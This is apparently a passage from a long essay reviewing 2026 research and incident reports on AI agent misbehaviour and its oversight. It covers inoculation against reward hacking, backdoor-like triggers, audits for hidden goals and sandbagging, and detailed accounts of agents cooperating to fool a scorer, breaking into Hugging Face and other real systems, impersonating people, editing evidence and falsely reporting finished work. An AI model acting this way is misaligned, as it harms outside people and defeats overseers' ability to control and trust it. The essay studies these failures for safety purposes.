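The other remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which the developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. People also distinguish permitted deception from dishonesty. A child who lies in a card game that allows lying doesn't conclude that she is a liar. With such an instruction, the Llama models still cheated on the tests, but they misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found this the most reliable of the remedies they tried.

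Trial and error succeeded here. Researchers noticed an unexpected failure, worked out a probable cause, and found a fix that also worked in situations it did not cover, including the blackmail and the invented violation. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports another success. Two Qwen models trained with a sentence in their instructions that pointed towards a loophole, and they used the loophole nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence, the hacking almost disappeared.

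Satvik Golechha and colleagues also reproduced Anthropic's experiment in 2026, but found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. Nobody has fully explained why the results differ.

### A correction that seemed to work

An instruction helps only while the developers control the training. Jose and Stastny wondered whether teaching the model the right belief in advance would protect it during any later training. They generated about 56,000 documents, such as magazine-style articles, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. They trained the model on these before exposing it to the faulty tests.

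The model had learned the lesson by every direct measure. It described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea to related questions, defended it in debates and judged its own cheating more leniently. The researchers had good reason to expect success, since the same idea works when it is in the instructions.

After learning to cheat, however, these models behaved worse than cheating models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across the training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. They also learned to cheat sooner and more reliably. Jose and Stastny think the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and bad behaviour instead of replacing it.

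The method did work when the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions that had no previous connection with it. Models that learned to cheat then picked up those opinions, as the researchers intended. Trying to override an existing association backfired, but the models looked equally convinced in both cases, so an overseer who only questioned them would not have known which result to expect.

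### Good behaviour until the subject comes up

Even a fix that passes the usual tests may leave the fault in place for some topics. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes containing poison and the rest were ordinary. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked for help with boredom on a road trip, but it did 8.7% of the time when the question was about a fishing trip. These questions weren't about cooking, so the model wasn't merely repeating poisonous recipes. Similarly, when asked about making quick money, it gave misaligned answers only if the question mentioned the maritime industry.

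Dubiński and colleagues then tested several remedies for emergent misalignment on models trained on the insecure code. They asked each model the standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, then repeated them with some feature of the training examples added. For two of the remedies, the added feature was a request to write the answer as a piece of code.

| Remedy | Misaligned answers, standard questions | With a reminder of the training |
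|---|---|---|
| **Dilute the bad code to 20% (GPT-4o)** | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| **Dilute the bad code to 20% (GPT-4.1)** | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| **Train on 10,000 good conversations afterwards (GPT-4o)** | Near zero | 0.4% |
| **Have users ask for the bad code for teaching (GPT-4.1)** | Near zero | 7.1% |

Dilution is the most worrying case because it resembles ordinary training, in which a few bad examples may slip in among many good ones. Even 5% insecure code left some misalignment. Training on good conversations afterwards worked far better, leaving only about one answer in 250 misaligned, and only with the reminder. A tester who read 100 such answers would have about a two in three chance of seeing nothing wrong.

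The result in the last row changes a conclusion of the original research. Betley's team had used the teaching examples as a comparison and found no misalignment, which seemed to show that a legitimate reason made the bad code harmless. However, GPT-4.1 misbehaves when the question mentions a class and a legitimate purpose, while GPT-4o does so at a rate of only 0.3%.

Inoculation can create a new trigger for the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without a remedy, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when the prompt included a formatting instruction from the training. The researchers tried inoculating them with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models seldom or never claimed to be Hitler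 without that instruction, but did so in nearly all their answers when it appeared again. Some also did so when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. A differently worded inoculation worked better, and the persona returned only with instructions very close to the one used in that inoculation.

The source of the examples also matters. Companies usually train a model on its own attempts, but most of these experiments used answers from elsewhere. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own false answers to trivia questions under an inoculating instruction, that exact instruction later produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the answers came from another model. Similar or opposite instructions produced no misaligned answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 also improved a lot when it learned from its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

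In *Countdown-Code*, removing the sentence about the loophole stopped the hacking, as a developer would want. But the models had learned to hack when they saw that sentence, and Dubiński's results suggest that other sentences of the same form might bring the hacking back.

This failure is easier to search for than the boiler in Hugh's shop because its triggers resemble the training examples, which developers have. They can write tests that look like coding tasks, recipes or whatever else was in the training data, although there may be a great many kinds to cover. But they would first have to suspect the data.

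### Finding a flaw without being told what it is

In all these experiments the researchers knew what they had changed, but a real overseer usually doesn't. The fairest test is therefore a *blind audit*, in which one team plants a flaw and another tries to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue whatever it believed reward models overrate, including invented preferences, such as one for chocolate in every recipe. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three found it by examining the model's internal activity, probing its behaviour and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but couldn't see its internals or training data, failed.

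This result supports Christiano's view, since the auditors found a flaw nobody had described to them before it caused any harm. It also shows how much an audit's success depends on access, and most users and many outside inspectors have only the kind of access the fourth team had. The teams also knew there was something to find, which is often the hardest part to know.

Underperformance can be harder to find than a strange goal. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to do worse than they could on certain tasks, and another team tried to tell them apart from models that were doing their best. The second team couldn't do so reliably, partly because a capable model can convincingly imitate a weaker one. Training a suspected model on a single correct demonstration brought out its hidden ability. But this training sometimes also improved models that had not been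 trained to underperform, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

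## Failures observed in real agents

Auditors in those experiments knew that somebody had trained a flaw into the model, but people who run real agents usually learn about a flaw from something the agent has already done. In 2026, several developers and testers published long accounts of such cases. These accounts are detailed enough for us to ask whether each outcome was worse than the baseline and whether anyone had considered that kind of failure beforehand.

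### The attack on Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they were taking a test called ExploitGym. It gives each agent a program with a known weakness, and the agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness can't be used. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

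On 8 July one agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task honestly and left a request for help where other agents could see it. That request grew into the message board on which about 1,200 agents cooperated. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task in the test. That would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent obtained its flag. But some agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, which includes that check, and they expected to fail it.

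Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that most of the activity on the board soon went into ways of fooling the check that didn't exist. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. None of this improved their scores.

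The outcome was much worse than if OpenAI had never run the test. Without the test, OpenAI would have lacked one measurement, but Hugging Face would have kept its code private.

Christiano expected that an agent that misjudged a person would waste some time but not do serious harm. These agents misjudged a scorer, which led to a break-in at another company. But they weren't approval-directed, because they looked for whatever would make the scorer pass them at the end, whereas Arthur asks at every step whether Hugh would approve of it. Some of them could evidently have answered that question. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then carried on to get the solution.

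Another agent hesitated for similar reasons until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation. Arthur never confuses his single overseer with anybody else, but these agents accepted approval from one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, and some tried to stop the others from copying private data.

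### Ten weeks of warning signs

The message board began harmlessly on 12 May, during training, when an agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own. Within two weeks, agents had also found a way onto the internet.

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this several times:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
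- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, and decided that they didn't need to stop the run.
- **5 July.** The agents had overloaded the server that hosted the board. Staff found signs of an intruder with full control of it, took it offline and closed the routes they knew about. The repair also wiped the board.
- **19 July.** An alarm about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems started the investigation that uncovered the attack on Hugging Face.

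Hugging Face had found the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

Staff took the server offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. This is very close to what Yudkowsky predicted in *Nearest unblocked strategy*. The agents found the new route themselves, whereas in the Go experiments an outsider had to search for each new fault. However, staff had only repaired a server and nobody had retrained the agents to stop cheating, so the episode is weak evidence about how well retraining would have worked.

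Training had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI later found that, over one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but it got hold of the original, copied it and earned a high reward. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has observed, but nobody caught this one in time, so training reinforced it. Wentworth had warned of the same problem with training on people's ratings.

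OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The agents' cunning didn't delay the discovery, because they seldom tried to deceive people, though they put a lot of work into deceiving the automated scorer.

OpenAI then shut down ExploitGym, locked away the main model and began training later models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. It isn't clear yet how well this worked. In September the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported that in simulations the newer GPT-6 Astra attempted supply-chain attacks without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install.

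### Claude and the imaginary simulation

On 30 July Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents, and it later found a fourth. Each model was doing a hacking exercise with a fictional target. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. Anthropic has studied the first three in depth:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
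- **Claude Mythos 5**, a powerful model with restricted access, uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers install from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a copy of the whole thing. It broke into outsiders' accounts, then realised its mistake and stopped at once. When researchers replayed the episode, it usually carried on.

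Anthropic at first judged these cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It has since withdrawn that judgement. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but generally attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue the task.

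Two of these outcomes were clearly worse than the baseline, since one company lost records and another had an intruder in its database. It is less clear whether Anthropic had considered this kind of failure. It doesn't regard the failures as a new kind. For example, Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic found no warning of anything this severe in its checks before release, and it had never tested a hacking exercise that combined conflicting signs about whether the exercise was real with a task that had no permitted solution. If a failure counts as considered only when somebody could have written a test for it, Anthropic had considered the separate elements but not their combination.

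Anthropic has now written that test, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true.

A monitor can make the same mistake as the agent it watches. After the incidents, Anthropic had new monitors read the models' reasoning in the original transcripts. They caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted its reasoning that nothing in the exercise was real. Similarly, Hugh approved plan C because he didn't know about the boiler. Anthropic's live monitors did catch the behaviour reliably.

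### The maintainer who refused

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately left internet access on to see what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations across ten of those runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity so that the activity would look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

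The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI did, although it admits that nobody was watching the exercise as it ran.

AISI has found no resulting harm, so judged by its outcome this was a mild failure. The outcome was mild because a volunteer was careful, and AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases. An overseer who looked only at outcomes would put an attempt like this in the same category as the goblins.

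AISI had some reason to expect trouble, having reported a week before the incident that it had found cheating in all of its hacking tests. But it didn't anticipate that agents would target real people, and it hadn't thought it necessary to tell them not to. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. The models became more capable while their access stayed the same, which is how behaviour changes in a context disaster.

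### When the task can't be done

In all these cases, the agents had run into something they couldn't do as intended, or thought they couldn't. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed.

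Each time, the agent could have failed mildly by reporting that it was stuck, which would have done the overseer little good or harm. Christiano expected that an agent would do nothing or ask if it couldn't work out what Hugh wanted. But OpenAI had trained its main model to be highly persistent, and the agents rarely gave up. They were more likely to join the board when the task was harder and when they reasoned for longer.

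Much smaller obstacles can also lead agents to take risky actions. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or fetching a web page, and then introduced a problem, such as a missing file or a page that returned an error. Nobody was attacking or misleading the agents. In 1,244 of 1,920 runs (65%), the agent took a medium- or high-risk action, such as searching through unrelated files, getting round an access restriction or trying to email a stranger. In at least half of those runs, it didn't tell the user.

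One agent was looking on a researcher's website for a text file that didn't exist. It found the researcher's public code and read every text file there. One of the files was a well-known AI safety test, which included requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter eventually reached the university administration and campus security. The user would have been much better off without the agent, and it's hard to imagine anyone writing a test for that sequence of events.

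The software around a model affects how the model fails. Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 in four different agent programs and gave each program a missing web page 120 times. The table shows the number of runs with each behaviour.

| Agent program | Searched the web too widely | Tried to contact outsiders | Made false or unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claw Code** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Codex** | 18 | 40 | 80 |
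| **HAL** | 83 | 65 | 2 |
| **Magentic-One** | 49 | 8 | 1 |

The model was the same throughout, so ability alone can't explain these differences. Giving GPT-5 more time to think didn't reduce the problem either. The study measured risk, not harm. Many of the runs it counts probably left the user no worse off, but they would still mislead an overseer. A Codex user who read only the final message would often have believed something false about a missing page. Greenblatt complained of the same overselling in Claude.

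### Agents that wait to be told

Other agents fail in the way Christiano expected. In February 2026, for the study *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, storage and access to a chat server, and let twenty researchers try to break them for two weeks. The agents ran on Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5, an open model. They could schedule work for themselves but rarely did, and they kept asking for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own.

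One agent, told to check its email and reply when appropriate, repeatedly answered the same messages. Its owners revised the instruction over several days before settling on having it answer only unread messages. The agent underperformed, but its owners were able to correct it through repeated revisions, which required little more than patience.

The same agents also did damage. A researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and later to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting its whole email account. After she confirmed, it did so and lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a job when the state of the computer showed that they hadn't.

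Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often they do. They also left out the security precautions that the makers of the agent software recommend, and invited people to cause trouble. Still, the study shows that the same agent can be both timid and reckless within a fortnight, so Christiano's inert agent and Yudkowsky's inventive one aren't necessarily different systems.

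### How often it happens

A dramatic incident says little about frequency until we know how many runs went well. The available counts are these:

| What happened | Runs | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude broke into real systems** | 6 | About 141,000 hacking-test runs that might have had internet access |
| **Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations** | 9 | 43 runs of AISI's exercise |
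| **GPT-5.6 Sol did the same** | 1 | 35 runs of AISI's exercise |
| **An agent did something risky after a simple error** | 1,244 | 1,920 runs with an error |

The figures in the first row, which cover the incidents Anthropic found in its original search, come to about one run in 23,500. After finding the fourth incident, which involved one more run, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. That makes one run in 69 million. But most of those transcripts offered no opportunity for a break-in, and in the replication, where there was one, Mythos 5 took it about four times in five. Somebody deciding whether to trust an agent with an ordinary job might start with the one-in-69-million rate, but should use the four-in-five rate when deciding whether to give Mythos 5 an impossible hacking task.

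Even a low failure rate can mean a lot of damage. At one break-in per 23,500 tasks, a company that ran a million such tasks a day would have about 43 break-ins daily. If each one could cost more than all the successful runs earned, the company would still lose money on average. Christiano's low-stakes setting rules out this case.

The high rates may not reflect what customers see, because most of the serious cases happened with safeguards off. OpenAI found that its agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Anthropic believes that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. Jha and colleagues used commercial models mostly with default settings, although they gave two of the agent programs full access to the computer, as they say many users do. Their results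 are therefore a better guide to what customers see when something goes wrong.

These results show no clear trend with ability. Mythos 5 was the worst of the models Anthropic tested on its replication, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better, which would be hard to explain if harmful behaviour simply grew with ability. But OpenAI's newer model did worse than its predecessors in AISI's simulations, so developers don't seem able to reliably train such behaviour away.

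### Who had predicted what

These types of failure were already known. OpenAI's example of cheating for reward is a boat-racing program from about a decade earlier, which circled to collect points and never finished the course. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* had described models that cheated on tests although they were aware that users wouldn't want them to. Fortune noted in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that safety researchers had warned for years of incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

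Some predictions were more exact. In March 2026 AISI published a test of whether agents can break out of a sandbox, so by the strict rule somebody had considered that failure four months before it happened. The rebuilt message board followed the pattern in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, which Yudkowsky had described a decade earlier without knowing about the message board.

Specialists still got the details wrong. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had written about AI takeover, yet in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) she lists five things she had badly misjudged when she began. She had assumed that a few agents had got out separately, that any messages between them were incidental, and that they wanted to steal the answers. She also hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some agents looked for other agents with little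 working time left and pressed them to volunteer.

Finally, she was surprised by the agents' interest in falsifying the records of their own work. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained an output that an agent had faked. Every fake the investigators saw was a small, obvious test. The agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, but human investigators read the same records.

Claiming that nobody foresaw any of this is risky, however. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed to "The Terrarium", a short story published there in which agents use emotional language to persuade others to sacrifice themselves, and pick on those with small remaining budgets. The story had already described the detail that surprised the investigators, though not in a form that anyone at OpenAI could have tested for.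 Another commenter, who recommended the report, wrote that the broad prediction had come true but that he had not accurately forecast the agents' reasoning.

In Claude's incidents, Mythos 5 described a situation with real stakes as a test and behaved badly on that basis. This is the reverse of the treacherous turn, the familiar worry that an AI will behave well in tests and badly once the stakes are real. The usual precaution against a treacherous turn is to make tests look more realistic, but making the real world easier to recognise may also help if a model can mistake it for a test.

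The treacherous turn hasn't appeared in these cases. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, and their cheating projects outlasted the individual agents because one handed its work to another before finishing. Even so, they were trying to pass a test they had been given. The closest any agent came to deceiving an overseer was in AISI's exercise, where Mythos 5 edited the evidence of what it had done, but it was trying to fool a stranger reviewing its code.

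Christiano never claimed that agents trained to get results would fail gently, so ExploitGym's agents are poor evidence against his prediction about Arthur. They are, however, evidence about what developers build. OpenAI trained for persistence and task success, and has only since begun to expand its use of graders that also judge the agent's methods.

### What the record leaves out

Most of what we know about these cases comes from companies that had a reason to look good and could choose how much to disclose. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but nobody found it until August because the company's first search missed it. Other companies may have similar cases in transcripts they haven't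 read.

Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the incidents as one phenomenon. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI agents went rogue again*, that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". On his view, the incidents of summer 2026 are stronger evidence of careless testing than of clever agents. He is right about the testing, but monitors would have caught these agents in the act without changing what they were inclined to do.

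The independent investigation was also limited. OpenAI chose the dates the METR team could examine, which excluded both the training runs in which the behaviour began and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The team couldn't run the main model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed any important removals. Commenters on LessWrong objected that an investigation on these terms isn't independent, though some added that it was much better than only OpenAI's account.

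A more worrying limit was the amount of material. The team had six days to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI time. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Greenblatt estimates was responsible for about 5% of the activity in the attack, did most of the reading. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The model summarising the episode failed to make clear that this was deceptive, and a second model suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The investigators saw no sign that either model did this on purpose. But they couldn't read the evidence without help from a system they were investigating, which is the position that Christiano's critics worry about overseers being in. This happened even though the agents still wrote down most of their plans in something like English.

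Another weakness of tests is that models can recognise them. AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research and found that, when asked, all of them could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use. This makes it hard to tell whether the newer Claude models did better in Anthropic's replication because they had become more careful or because they had become better at recognising tests.

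Hindsight affects any judgement about what people foresaw. OpenAI's monitors perform very well on the July transcripts partly because staff improved them after studying the incident. The note of 12 May now looks like an early sign of trouble, but at the time it was one stray file among the many produced by an enormous training run. Betley's team asked researchers to rate how likely various outcomes were before publishing its results on emergent misalignment, but nobody ran a similar survey about possible incidents in June. The nearest substitute is Cotra's list, which she wrote from memory after the investigation.

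At the end of August 2026, Cotra forecast that within six months (by the end of February 2027), leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting operation of their own inside an AI company. The forecast is about ability, so it could come true without any agent trying. If an agent did try and succeeded, its developer might not know.
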